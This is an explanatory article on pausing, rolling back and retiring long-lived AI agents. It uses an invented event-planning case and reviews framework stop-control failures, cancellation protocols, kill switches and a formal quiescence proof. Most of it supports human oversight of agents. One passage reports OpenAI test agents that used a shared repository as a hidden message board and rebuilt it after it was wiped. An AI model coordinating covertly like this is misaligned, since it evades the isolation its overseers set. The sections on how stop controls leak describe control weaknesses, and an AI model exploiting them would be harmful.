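# Shutdown and rollback of long-lived AI agents that hold state and commitments

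## What a long-lived agent holds, and what it means to pause, revert or retire it

A long-lived AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools and whose behaviour depends on records it has kept from earlier sessions. People use such agents to manage calendars, follow up with suppliers, place orders and run projects for weeks or months. Stopping one is harder than closing an ordinary program because it may have payments in progress, half-made bookings and outstanding promises to people or other agents, which all exist outside the process that the operator can halt. Returning the agent to an earlier saved version restores its own records but leaves the rest of the world as it is.

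Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, the model changes nothing outside the conversation. An agent program runs the model in a loop and gives it a goal and a list of tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a payment service. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format to do something such as send a message or pay a sum. The program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. Stopping the model does not cancel a call that the program has already passed to a bank or a hotel.

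Developers have usually built agents that reset after each task. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, calls this design episodic. The agent receives a task, calls its tools, returns a result and discards what it learned. The reset makes safety easier to reason about because nothing from earlier tasks can affect the agent. If its current instructions are clean and its current tool calls have permission, it behaves well.

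The survey defines an always-on agent as one whose policy (the rule by which it picks its next action) draws at any time *t* on state from before *t*, not only on its current instructions. To qualify, a system needs an identity that persists across restarts, durable records that it owns and can change, and some way of using those records in later actions. It doesn't need to run without interruption. An agent that runs once a day qualifies if it acts on the records it kept, while one that runs around the clock doesn't if it clears its records between requests. "Long-lived" is therefore a less misleading name for the same kind of system. Ding and colleagues add that where the records have consequences, the system should be able to record what information it had, when it had it and why it acted, and somebody should be able to find and repair bad records. They think current systems often fail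 to meet this obligation.

Such agents are in ordinary use. OpenAI launched its Dots on 29 September 2026 as "always-on agents" (OpenAI, *Introducing dots*). Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after the user closes the chat (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Dots remember past conversations and decisions, and ask the user before they change a password, permanently delete data or install software (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). On 2 December OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan. They can send emails and make purchases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Muse, Meta's competing agent, drew more than 10 million people in the US and Canada in a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*).

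In one everyday use described in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. Until the shop answers, the user has a pending request with a third party and relies on the Dot to keep track of it.

### An invented example

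The following case is invented. An event-planning firm has run an agent for eight months. The agent reads the firm's mail, books venues and suppliers, and pays small sums from the firm's account. It is Wednesday, and the agent is arranging an evening at the theatre, supper, and a night in a hotel for a client's staff. Several of the arrangements are unfinished.

- On Tuesday the agent sent the hotel a $200 deposit. It has had no reply, neither a receipt nor an error.
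- This morning it placed a 48-hour hold on 80 theatre seats. If nobody pays by Friday morning, the theatre releases them.
- It has promised the caterer's agent, a program that the catering company runs, a yes or no on the supper by the end of Friday.
- A scheduled job orders flowers for the firm's regular clients every Monday.
- Two sub-agents, which the main agent started and gave part of the work, are running. One is collecting quotes for coach hire and the other is emailing guests about their diets.
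- The agent's memory contains a false entry. The client asked for 60 places. Three weeks ago, when the agent condensed its older notes, it confused this figure with last year's, and its memory has given 80 ever since.

The firm is the agent's principal, the organisation on whose behalf it acts. The deposit, the hold and the emails to guests are external effects, meaning changes outside the agent's own records. The promise to the caterer is a commitment: something that the agent or its principal owes to another party. (Whether it binds the firm is a question for the law.)

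### The kinds of state

An agent's state is everything it keeps that can affect a later action. Memory is the most studied part, and Ding and colleagues' survey divides it into four kinds. Episodic traces are the raw log of conversations, tool calls and results. The agent distils these into semantic facts (the client has 60 staff), preferences (the owner likes aisle seats) and procedural skills, which are stored routines for a job that once went well. An error in a skill can do more damage than an error in a fact, because the model treats a fact as evidence but executes a skill. Preferences can also harden into rules, as in one case from the survey where a liking for fast checkout becomes, over many harmless exchanges, permission to skip confirmation on a purchase. Facts go out of date. OpenAI, explaining changes to ChatGPT's memory, wrote that saved memories tend to "go stale over time and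 eventually become incorrect or irrelevant".

A task ledger records work in progress, including deadlines, dependencies and half-finished operations, so that an agent can carry on after a restart. The planner's ledger holds the theatre deadline and Friday's answer to the caterer. If a ledger is out of date, the agent can resume a job that somebody has since finished or cancelled.

A permission is a rule about what the agent may do. For example, users of Dots can define what a Dot can do on its own, as OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains. A credential is the token, password or signed-in session that an outside service checks before it accepts a request. The service checks only the credential, not the permission, so a token can keep working long after the user's consent has lapsed. Ortiz reported in *Dots opens up* (2026) that Dots can sign in to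 websites through a password manager. ChatGPT's browser can also keep a session signed in for future tasks, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), which means the credential remains usable between tasks.

Little research addresses who or what may authorise a stored record to influence an action. Ding and colleagues found the question in 72 of the 435 works they collected, while 269 dealt with retrieving records. They describe the collection as a map of the field rather than a census, but their later searches specifically targeted work on authority and recovery, so the true share is unlikely to be much higher.

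Triggers are stored conditions for acting without a fresh instruction, such as the schedule for the Monday flower order. According to the same OpenAI notes, ChatGPT users on the Plus and Pro plans have been able since August 2026 to set tasks that start on an event in another app, such as new mail in Gmail, a post in a Slack channel or activity on a proposed code change in GitHub. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Tag, an agent that works in Slack, lists scheduled routines next to memory notes among the things the agent stores. With a trigger, an agent keeps acting on an old approval. Somebody agreed to the flower order months ago, and nothing in the schedule shows whether they would agree today.

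Shared state is anything that more than one user or agent can read or write. It is hard to correct because it gets copied. The planner's sub-agents received the figure of 80 in their instructions, so correcting the main agent's memory leaves two wrong copies in use. Copies are a problem even for one user with one assistant. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a remembered fact from ChatGPT to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, then check the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps. The deletion can take time to spread, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

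External effects lie outside the agent's state, and the survey treats them as linked to it. They often have no literal undo, because the agent does not own the thing it changed. What the agent can keep is the link: a note of which records led to which effect. Ding and colleagues build this into their formal model, where each item of state is a record

*s* = ⟨*v*, *a*, *c*, *m*, *p*, *r*, *k*, *τ*⟩

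with eight fields. For the planner's guest count, a complete record would look like this:

| Field | What it holds | The guest-count entry |
|---|---|---|
| *v*, value | the content | "80 guests" |
| *a*, authority | what permits the record to influence an action | the client's instruction to book |
| *c*, scope | the users, tasks, tools and times it applies to | this outing only |
| *m*, mutability | whether the agent may revise it, replace it, let it fade or must leave it alone | open to revision |
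| *p*, provenance | its sources and what happened to them | the client's email, then the condensing of notes |
| *r*, recoverability handle | links to the decisions and effects it influenced | the theatre hold, the sub-agents' instructions |
| *k*, actionability | evidence, preference, policy, skill or executable commitment | evidence |
| *τ*, timestamp | its place in the order of events | three weeks ago |

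Most memory systems represent only *v* explicitly. An operator who sees only "80 guests" can change the number if they know it is wrong. They need *p* to trace the error to the condensing step, and *r* to discover that the theatre is now holding 20 seats too many.

A sceptic could argue that this bookkeeping isn't worth the trouble because most agent state is disposable. An agent can overwrite a wrong preference, and an assistant with one trusted user has little need of fine-grained authorisation. Ding and colleagues accept this for short-lived state and limit their claim to state that is both retained and consequential. But it is hard to tell in advance which state will be consequential. The owner's taste for aisle seats is probably disposable, but the guest count looked equally harmless until the agent used it to reserve seats.

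### Pause, rollback and retirement

Suppose the firm's owner notices the wrong guest count on Wednesday afternoon and kills the agent's process, the running program. The $200 may or may not have reached the hotel, and the owner is now less likely to find out if the only trace of the request was in the process's working memory. The theatre's hold still expires on Friday morning. The caterer still expects an answer and may be turning other work away. The scheduler is a separate program, so it places the flower order on Monday as planned. The sub-agents also run as separate processes, with their own copies of the credentials, so they keep emailing guests about an event for 80. The false entry is still on disk, and the agent will read it when it next starts.

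How much stopping an agent can prevent depends on which changes have already committed. A change commits once it counts as done and nobody can simply drop it. An email commits when the mail server sends it, and a $200 deposit commits when the bank records it in its books. The agent's own note that it "sent" the money doesn't show that the bank recorded the deposit, so without a reply the agent cannot tell whether the $200 has moved.

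A pause is a stop after which the operator intends the same agent to resume. It should preserve the agent's memory, its permissions, its ledger and its place in each unfinished task. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that users can pause their dot at any time. For the planner, an hour's pause would do little harm, but a pause until Monday would lose the seats even if it preserved the agent perfectly.

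Rollback returns the agent's own state to an earlier saved version, known as a checkpoint. Operators use it when the current state is faulty and they trust an older copy. It discards everything the agent has stored since then, true or false. To remove the false guest count this way, the firm would have to go back more than three weeks. The restored agent would have the right number but no record of the deposit, the hold or the promise to the caterer, all of which would still exist. For a single wrong entry, the firm would do better to pause the agent, correct the figure wherever it has spread and ring the theatre.

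The survey uses "rollback" more widely, for reverting a stored fact, unwinding a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect that has committed in somebody else's system. Its count of 27 works with any rollback mechanism combines all three uses. In the narrow sense, rollback covers only the agent's internal records. A committed payment can't be erased, so it needs compensation, which is a new action, such as a refund, that offsets the earlier one.

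Retirement permanently ends the agent's activity, authority and open business. The agent no longer needs to be able to act, but the firm must keep enough of its records to settle other people's claims. The firm still owes the caterer an answer, it may have $200 held by the hotel, and somebody must decide whether to continue the flower deliveries. The agent's ledger and log may be the only complete list of this business. If the firm wipes them on the first day, for tidiness or privacy, it will have to learn what was on the list from people's complaints.

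## Pausing an agent: what a stop command reaches and who is left waiting

Pausing an agent deletes nothing and lets the same agent resume later. It is a mild step only if the stop control stops the agent's effects as well as its program, and if the people dealing with the agent can manage without it for a while. Tests of agent software in 2026 found that common stop controls let effects through. Whether those people can wait depends on deadlines that the operator may never have seen.

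### Stop controls in agent frameworks

Few developers write the loop that runs an agent themselves. They take it from a framework, a software library that calls the model, carries out its tool calls and offers some controls for stopping. An approval gate holds a run (one execution of the agent on a task) until a person has said yes or no to a sensitive step. Cancellation ends a run early, and a timeout ends it at a deadline. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, wrote down what an operator would naturally expect of these controls and then checked whether they deliver it. The expectation has four clauses:

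- **Approval:** between the pause and the person's decision, no effect that the pause should hold back takes place.
- **Rejection:** an effect that the person rejects never takes place.
- **Resume:** each effect takes place at most once, even if the run stops and starts again.
- **Cancellation and timeout:** once the caller sees that the run has stopped, no further effect of that run lands.

An effect counts from the moment it commits. No vendor promises all this in a specification. Khan infers it from the names of the controls and from documentation such as LangGraph's, which describes a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". A maintainer could fairly reply that the vendor only ever promised to pause one branch. That might settle whether the behaviour is a bug, but it doesn't help an owner who clicked "reject" and assumed nothing had happened.

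Khan tested six open-source frameworks without using a language model. Each test is a small workflow built around one control. Plain functions stand in for the tools and log a line at the point where a real tool would send the email or take the payment. Khan fixed in advance what would count as a violation, so every test has a yes-or-no result. In the table, "yes" means the unwanted effect happened.

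| Framework | Parallel effect during an approval pause | Effect repeated on resume | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LangGraph.js | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | yes | no | yes | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | yes | no | yes | yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes | no | yes | no |
| CrewAI | has no gate before the action | no result | yes | effect lands, then the timeout error appears |

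The approval failure is the most serious, since it defeats the purpose of asking. Suppose one branch of the event-planning agent's work asks the owner to approve the theatre payment while a parallel branch emails the guests their seating details. The framework suspends the payment branch but lets the email branch finish. The owner sees that 80 is wrong and rejects the request, but the guests already have the email. Answering faster would not help, because in Khan's traces the parallel action finished before the framework returned control to any program that could deliver the owner's answer.

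Khan tested how far this leak extends by generating 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, which runs an agent in rounds. In each round, every branch that is ready runs, and then the next round begins. All 577 effects that ran in the same round as the approval request went through during the pause. None of the 363 effects that depended on the approval did, nor did any of the 331 that parallel branches had scheduled for later rounds. A LangGraph developer can therefore avoid the leak by placing everything that should wait after the approval step. But the developer has to foresee what should wait, and the person clicking "reject" usually can't see how the branches run.

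When LangGraph resumes after a pause, it runs the paused step again from the beginning, so an email sent just before the approval request goes out twice. The three frameworks that passed this test save the results of finished work and reuse them.

Cancellation can fail because many tools run on a worker thread, a separate strand of execution inside the program, and Python has no safe way to kill a thread from outside. The framework stops waiting for the thread and reports the run as cancelled, but the thread keeps running and calls the bank. Tools written in Python's interruptible style stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tried them, but the equivalent code in LangGraph.js kept running. Whether cancellation works therefore depends on how the developer wrote the tool, which an operator has no reason to know.

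The timeout results are more encouraging because the frameworks handle timeouts differently. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan used the programming language's usual deadline, and the action still took effect after the deadline passed. The OpenAI Agents SDK doesn't allow a timeout on a tool it can't interrupt, which is inconvenient for developers but prevents them from setting a deadline that doesn't work.

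Users have run into some of these problems in practice. Khan collected 13 incidents from the issue trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six involve work that was repeated on resume, two involve work that continued after it was cancelled, and five involve mix-ups between parallel approval requests. None of those five describes an action taking effect while someone was still deciding, so the evidence for that failure, the worst one, comes from experiments.

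More robust software fixes only part of this. Temporal, an engine for long-running business processes, keeps a journal of completed actions, and in Khan's tests it did not repeat them when it resumed. It still allowed a parallel effect to happen while the workflow waited for approval, though nothing in Temporal's documentation suggests it would prevent this. A cancelled action also ran to completion unless it reported back at intervals, because Temporal delivers cancellations through those reports.

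### How often an agent triggers the leak

The framework tests show that an effect can go through during an approval pause, but how often this happens depends on whether the model requests several actions in one turn. Khan ran four models on LangGraph, 300 times each, using three tasks likely to produce such requests. An effect went through during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's chat model.

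The leak occurred every time a model requested approval and the consequential action together. This is unsurprising, because the experiment puts the two on parallel branches, and the model-free tests had already shown that LangGraph leaks in that arrangement. The informative figure is how often models request both at once, and the choice of tasks raises it.

On ordinary benchmark tasks, the models tended to look things up in parallel and then make changes one at a time. Khan examined 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. In 71 turns that included an action needing approval, neither model added a harmless lookup. GPT-4o made two changes at once in 9 of its 52 such turns, and Claude never did.

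This habit varies with the task, so it would be unwise to rely on it. Khan also gave GPT-4o jobs of two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, and the model issued both in a single turn in all 500 runs. An event planner has many such jobs, like booking a coach and telling the guests. All of these models are well behind the best current ones, whose rates may be higher or lower. The frameworks' behaviour, though, doesn't depend on the model.

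### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that sits between the agent's tools and the outside world. A tool submits each effect to the gate and acts only if the gate releases it. The submission identifies the run and the effect, and indicates whether a person has to approve the effect. The effect's identifier is an idempotency key, which stays the same if the agent repeats the request, so the repeat has no second effect. The gate applies its rules in a fixed order.

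1. If the operator has cancelled the run, refuse the effect.
2. If the gate has already released this key for this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected it, refuse it.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The gate applies the rule on cancelled runs first, so it refuses a payment that a leftover thread submits after the run has ended. This makes it a fence, a barrier that refuses requests made under authority that has ended. Khan also put the 1,200 live runs through SoundGate, and no effect leaked. On τ-bench, the gate added about a millisecond to each change and refused no legitimate changes.

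The guarantee holds only if every effect passes through the gate, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect one tool to the gate, that tool contacts the bank directly and nobody notices. Khan shows how the operating system can enforce the condition for network traffic by blocking every destination except the gate. The forgotten tool then fails visibly the first time the agent uses it. Effects that don't travel over the network, such as a write to a shared file that another program acts on, need further restrictions.

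If the planner generates a fresh key for each attempt at the hotel deposit, the gate can't detect a repeat and may let a second $200 through. If it uses one key for two different deposits, the gate blocks the later one, which is annoying but easy to spot. A key such as "hotel deposit, this outing" avoids both errors. Even then, a payment that the gate released just before the owner cancelled may still be on its way, so a fence alone can't show that no further effect is possible.

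### Stopping work that runs elsewhere

Much of the work an agent starts runs on other companies' machines, where the agent can cancel it only by sending a message. One example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server that receives a cancellation should stop the work, but it may ignore the notice if it has already finished or can't cancel the request. The notice may also arrive too late, and the July 2026 version of the protocol describes such notices as "fire and forget".

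MCP's rules on replies to cancelled requests are sensible for a search query but awkward for payments. After a cancellation, the server should send no response, and the client should ignore any that arrives anyway. If the planner cancels its request to pay the hotel, it will get no reply whether or not the money moved, and it may discard a receipt sent before the server received the cancellation. A developer who follows these rules for ordinary requests would do well to log late replies to anything that spends money.

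Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol agents use to give each other tasks, has the same limitation. Pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, which documents an A2A programming library, says a server will attempt to cancel a task but may fail because the task has finished or doesn't support cancellation. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, the instructions for a different A2A service, says that even a reply with the status "canceled" acknowledges only the intention to cancel and doesn't prove that the worker has stopped.

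OpenAI's emergency stop acts on the model. *Control Room*, published by OpenAI on 9 November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the models running in the company's research infrastructure and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), explains how the stop works. A monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a store of recent permission checks. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request it covers until the service is back.

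Cutting off an agent's model output is a strong control over what it does from then on, because the agent can't choose its next action without that output. It doesn't recall tool calls already under way, and a script started by an earlier output can keep running if it doesn't need the model again. Control Room also covers only research jobs, not the products customers use. OpenAI says it has other ways to shut down a model in those products.

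An operator also has to decide how many agents to stop. In Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, the setting is a smart home. A planning agent wrote a faulty schedule, an assistant read it and switched a lamp accordingly, and a separate automation agent ran two other devices without ever reading it. The researchers raised the alarm 15 seconds after the assistant began work and compared several responses:

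- If nobody did anything, 13 more faulty lamp commands went through in each run.
- Blocking the faulty schedule at its source made no difference, because the assistant had already read it. There were still 13.
- Stopping the faulty agent's whole team prevented all 13 but shut down the assistant.
- Blocking every device also prevented them, and left the automation agent, which had nothing to do with the fault, unable to work.

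Zhan and colleagues' own system records what each agent has read and stops only the actions that the bad data has reached. It blocked all the faulty lamp commands and let through all ten of the automation agent's commands. Like SoundGate, it needs every relevant message and action to pass through it. The planner's sub-agents already have the wrong guest count, so pausing only the planner would be like blocking the schedule at its source.

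Stopping every running agent may not be enough either, if the operator then starts new ones under the same conditions. Zhan and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's test agents, which were supposed to be isolated, used a shared software repository as a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days newly started agents had built another board, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

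### Participants that have already said yes

A stop control can work as designed and still cause trouble for other people. SoundGate guarantees that no effect happens until someone decides on it, but not that anyone will decide. If the owner goes home on Wednesday without looking at the theatre payment, the gate will still be holding it when the theatre releases the seats on Friday.

Database engineers have studied a stricter version of this problem since the 1970s. In two-phase commit, a program called the coordinator directs several databases to make a change together or not at all. If the hotel, the theatre and the caterer all kept their bookings in databases that support this procedure, the planner could act as the coordinator.

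1. The planner sends each participant the booking it wants and asks it to prepare.
2. A participant that can't take the booking votes no. One that can saves the booking as pending, locks the room or the seats against other customers, and votes yes.
3. If every vote is yes, the planner writes "commit" in its own log, and at that moment the whole arrangement commits. If anybody votes no or fails to answer in time, it writes "abort".
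4. The planner sends out the decision. The participants make their bookings final or drop them, and remove the locks.

The theatre can back out at any time before it votes. If it votes yes, it can no longer back out, because it has agreed to follow the decision either way.

Suppose the owner pauses the planner when all the votes are in but no decision has gone out. The theatre can't confirm the seats by itself, because the caterer may have voted no. It can't release them either, because the planner may have logged "commit" and told the hotel. The theatre can ask the others, and if one of them has received the decision, or hasn't voted and now refuses, it knows the outcome. If they have all voted yes and none has received the decision, they must all wait, and the theatre keeps 80 seats locked until the planner comes back. Its staff could force an outcome by hand, but that might contradict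 the planner's log.

A deliberate pause can be worse for the participants than a crash. A coordinator that crashes normally restarts, reads its log and sends out the decision, but a paused one stays paused until the person who paused it acts. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Jim Gray and Leslie Lamport, 2006) describes how to spread the decision over several machines so that others can complete it when one fails. A small firm can get some of the same benefit by keeping the agent's ledger where an employee can read it and authorizing that employee to confirm or cancel open commitments.

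Theatres and caterers don't let a customer's software lock their stock indefinitely. The theatre's 48-hour limit protects it, but the caterer has only a promise of an answer on Friday. Unlike a database that has voted to commit, the caterer can ring the firm or give up, but it first has to notice that no answer has come.

### Holds that expire during the pause

A lease is a right that lapses at a set time unless its holder renews it. If a program dies or is paused while holding a lease, it can block others only until the lease expires. Leases also create a danger that a paused program may resume after its lease has expired and carry on as if it were still valid.

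The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann analysed this case in his 2016 essay *How to do distributed locking*. He recommends protecting against it with a fencing token, a number that increases each time the lock service grants a lease. The timeline below applies his example to the planning firm. The firm lets only one agent at a time change a client's booking record, and each lease lasts ten minutes.

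1. **14:00.** The planner takes the lease and receives token 33.
2. **14:02.** It checks that its lease is valid and prepares to write "80 seats". Before the write goes out, the owner suspends the process.
3. **14:10.** The lease expires.
4. **14:11.** A replacement agent takes the lease, receives token 34 and writes "60 seats". The booking system stores 34 as the highest token it has seen.
5. **14:30.** The owner resumes the planner. The next instruction in its program is the write, so it sends "80 seats" with token 33.
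6. **14:30.** The booking system compares 33 with 34 and refuses the write.

Without the token, the planner would have overwritten the right number with the wrong one. It checked its lease, but the pause fell between the check and the write, and another check would leave another gap. Kleppmann's example was a program that froze for perhaps a minute or so while it cleared unused memory, but an operator's pause can last for days. Only the system that receives the write can reject it as outdated, because that system has seen the later token.

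That requirement is also the weak point. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who designed the locking method Kleppmann was criticising, replied that people need such locks most where they have no control over the shared resource. A resource that can check tokens already has a good means of protection. The planning firm can add a token check to its own booking record, but the theatre's website has no field for the firm's tokens. For effects outside the firm, the check has to happen at the last point the firm controls. Zhan and colleagues' gateway does this by rechecking each registered effect at the moment of commit, under the same lock that an incoming stop command has to take, so a stop can't take effect between the check and the commit.

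The theatre's 48-hour seat hold is also a lease. If the owner pauses the planner until Monday, its ledger will still show the seats on hold after the theatre has released them. The theatre can refuse payment against a lapsed hold, so it doesn't need a fencing token, but the firm is at risk. The planner might treat the refusal as a technical fault and buy 80 new seats at the current price, or it might email the guests that the theatre is confirmed before it tries to pay. When it resumes, the planner should first compare every deadline in its ledger with the current time and check with the theatre which seats are still on hold.

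It would be better to check the deadlines before pausing the agent. The owner could then pay for the seats, ask for more time or release them. Since the client wants only 60 places, the owner could also ring the theatre straight away, without using the agent, and give back 20 seats for it to sell.

### Halting in a safe state

Refineries and chemical plants have automatic systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (2026), by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at CSET, a Washington research centre, compares these systems with the "AI kill switches" that American policymakers have proposed to require. Some of the proposals would let officials order their use. The measures range from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting a whole data centre, and broader ones disrupt more unrelated activity. The paper recommends looking for the least disruptive measure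 that will halt the incident, finding out who controls it, and planning how to verify that it worked. If an agent has bookings and payments in progress, its operator also needs to know what the halt will leave unfinished.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state. An employer who stops a recruitment agent halfway through a batch of applications may have rejected some applicants and left others without an answer, and Article 14 gives no guidance on whether that is safe.

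The provision covers systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, so it would not apply to an ordinary event planner. The 2024 text set it to apply from 2 August 2026 in those areas, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest, so the duty may begin later than the 2024 text says.

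Automated driving has a more concrete rule, because cutting the power to a car at motorway speed would be dangerous. The engineering standard SAE J3016 uses the term minimal risk condition for a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, the car first asks the driver to take over. If the driver hasn't responded after ten seconds, the car can begin a controlled stop, normally slowing within its lane.

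A controlled stop can do harm if the system has misread the situation. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Staying there would have been safer, but its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over to the edge of the road and dragged her about 20 feet.

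In algorithmic trading, by contrast, the emergency rule focuses on requests that are still open. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires EU investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they use. A companion regulation requires the venues to be able to cancel a firm's orders if the firm can't do it for technical reasons. This helps when the faulty system is the one that would have to send the cancellation.

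Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described an extreme case in its 2013 order against Knight Capital, a trading firm. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Staff made the problem worse during the incident by removing new code from seven servers where it had been working properly. When the trading stopped, Knight held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million getting rid of them. A button that cancelled every open order would have limited the damage if pressed early, but people would still have had to deal with the positions Knight already held.

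The planner is closer to the trading firm than to the car. Its owner can cancel the unsent emails and unpaid bookings, like open orders, but the hotel deposit, if it went through, and the promise to the caterer remain after the agent stops, like positions. It would be risky to let the planner settle these before it pauses, as a car pulls over before it switches off, because its memory still gives the guest count as 80 and it might pay for 20 seats too many. The owner could restrict it to a few actions that don't depend on the disputed count, such as telling the caterer who will answer on Friday, and leave the rest to an employee.

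## Establishing that a stopped agent can cause nothing further

On Tuesday the planner sent a request to pay a $200 hotel deposit and got no reply. Its owner paused it on Wednesday. Before the firm can close its books on the outing, it needs to know whether the payment has gone through and whether it still could. These are separate questions, though operators tend to treat them as one. A bank statement with no deposit on it shows what has happened so far, but the request may still be waiting in a queue at the payment provider. If the provider guarantees to drop any request it hasn't carried out within two days, the firm can be sure by Friday that nothing more will happen, but it may still not know whether the hotel has the money.

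Quiescence means that no further effect can occur under a given grant of authority. It doesn't settle which effects have already occurred, and a fence alone can't establish it.

### Following one payment to the end

Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TrustBound*, work through almost the same case. A hotel agent asks for a $200 payment, no reply arrives before the timeout, and the business pauses the agent. In their design, agents never hold the payment credentials. They send requests to a payment service, which alone deals with the provider and keeps a journal. The model describes the situation at any moment by a state with five parts, (*J*, *I*, *R*, *E*, *F*):

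- *J*, the journal, lists every payment the service has recorded, each under its own identity.
- *I* lists the identities for which the service has ever issued authority to pay.
- *R* lists the rights that remain, meaning authority that can still produce a payment. It includes requests already with the provider.
- *E* lists the payments that have actually taken place. The service can't see this list directly.
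- *F* is the fence, which is false at the start and true once the operator has raised it.

Only five transitions can change the state:

| Transition | Condition | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Record *i* | fence down, *i* not in *J* | add *i* to *J* |
| Grant *i* | fence down, *i* in *J*, *i* not in *I* | add *i* to *I* and *R* |
| Deliver *i* | *i* in *R* | move *i* from *R* to *E* |
| Cancel *i* | none | remove *i* from *R* |
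| Fence | none | set *F* to true |

The service has to record a payment in its journal before it grants the authority to make that payment. If it granted the authority first and crashed before writing the entry, money could move with no record to prompt anyone to look for it. A payment is cancelled only when the authority to make it is irreversibly gone. A timeout, a stopped agent or a request to cancel isn't enough.

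The fence blocks recording and granting, but not delivery. In Nandi and colleagues' counterexample, a hotel payment is recorded and granted before the fence is raised, then delivered afterwards. Every step is allowed, yet the payment takes place after the fence is up. To reach quiescence, the service must also drain the remaining rights by establishing that each one has either produced its payment or can no longer do so.

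Their closure theorem says what fencing and draining achieve together. Let *s* be any state the service can reach with the fence up, and *t* any state that can follow it. Then

*J*(*t*) = *J*(*s*) and *R*(*t*) ∪ *E*(*t*) ⊆ *J*(*s*).

In words, the journal is final, and it contains every payment that has happened or still could. Now suppose that no right remains for anything in the journal, so *J*(*s*) ∩ *R*(*s*) = ∅, and that the provider's reports on those entries are truthful, so reported(*i*) holds exactly when *i* ∈ *E*(*s*). Then

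*R*(*t*) = ∅, *E*(*t*) = *E*(*s*), and *i* ∈ *E*(*t*) ⇔ *i* ∈ *J*(*s*) ∧ reported(*i*).

No right can reappear, and no further payment can occur. The payments already made are exactly the journal entries that the provider reports as paid.

A grant needs a journal entry, and delivery only turns an existing right into a payment, so every right and every payment has an entry. Once the fence is up, nothing can enter *J* or *R*, so if *R* is empty it stays empty, and without a right there is nothing to deliver. Only the last formula, which identifies the payments that took place, relies on truthful reports.

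The two questions have different answers in Nandi and colleagues' example, where the flight payment *f* has gone through and the hotel payment *h* is pending when the fence takes effect.

| Moment | *R* | *E* | What the service can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence up, hotel pending | {*h*} | {*f*} | flight paid, hotel unresolved |
| Provider pays the hotel, reply lost | ∅ | {*f*, *h*} | the same as before |
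| Service asks the provider | ∅ | {*f*, *h*} | both paid, books can close |

In the middle row no further payment is possible, but nobody at the business has the evidence to say so.

The researchers checked 14 results, including the theorem, in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. They also removed eight premises one at a time, such as the rule that recording comes before granting, and each time the proof failed. They then built the service and ran it against a simulated payment provider. Starting from one payment, they tried 144 orders of events such as granting, fencing, sending and cancelling. They ran each order with a normal reply, with a lost reply, and with an attempt abandoned before sending, in each case both with and without reopening the databases after every step. The service settled the accounts in 768 of the resulting 864 schedules. In the other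 96, some authority was still outstanding, and the service correctly did not close.

In another 96 cases, several programs worked on the same journal at once. The service resolved 78 and left 18 open because the payment was still pending. An earlier version had failed when one program read a payment as unfinished and stalled, another recorded the final outcome, and the stalled program then recorded its old reading. Both readings were true when the programs took them, but the service recorded a contradiction and could never close the case. The repair either holds a lock during each read or numbers the reads so that the service can refuse a late one, much as a fencing token exposes an outdated write.

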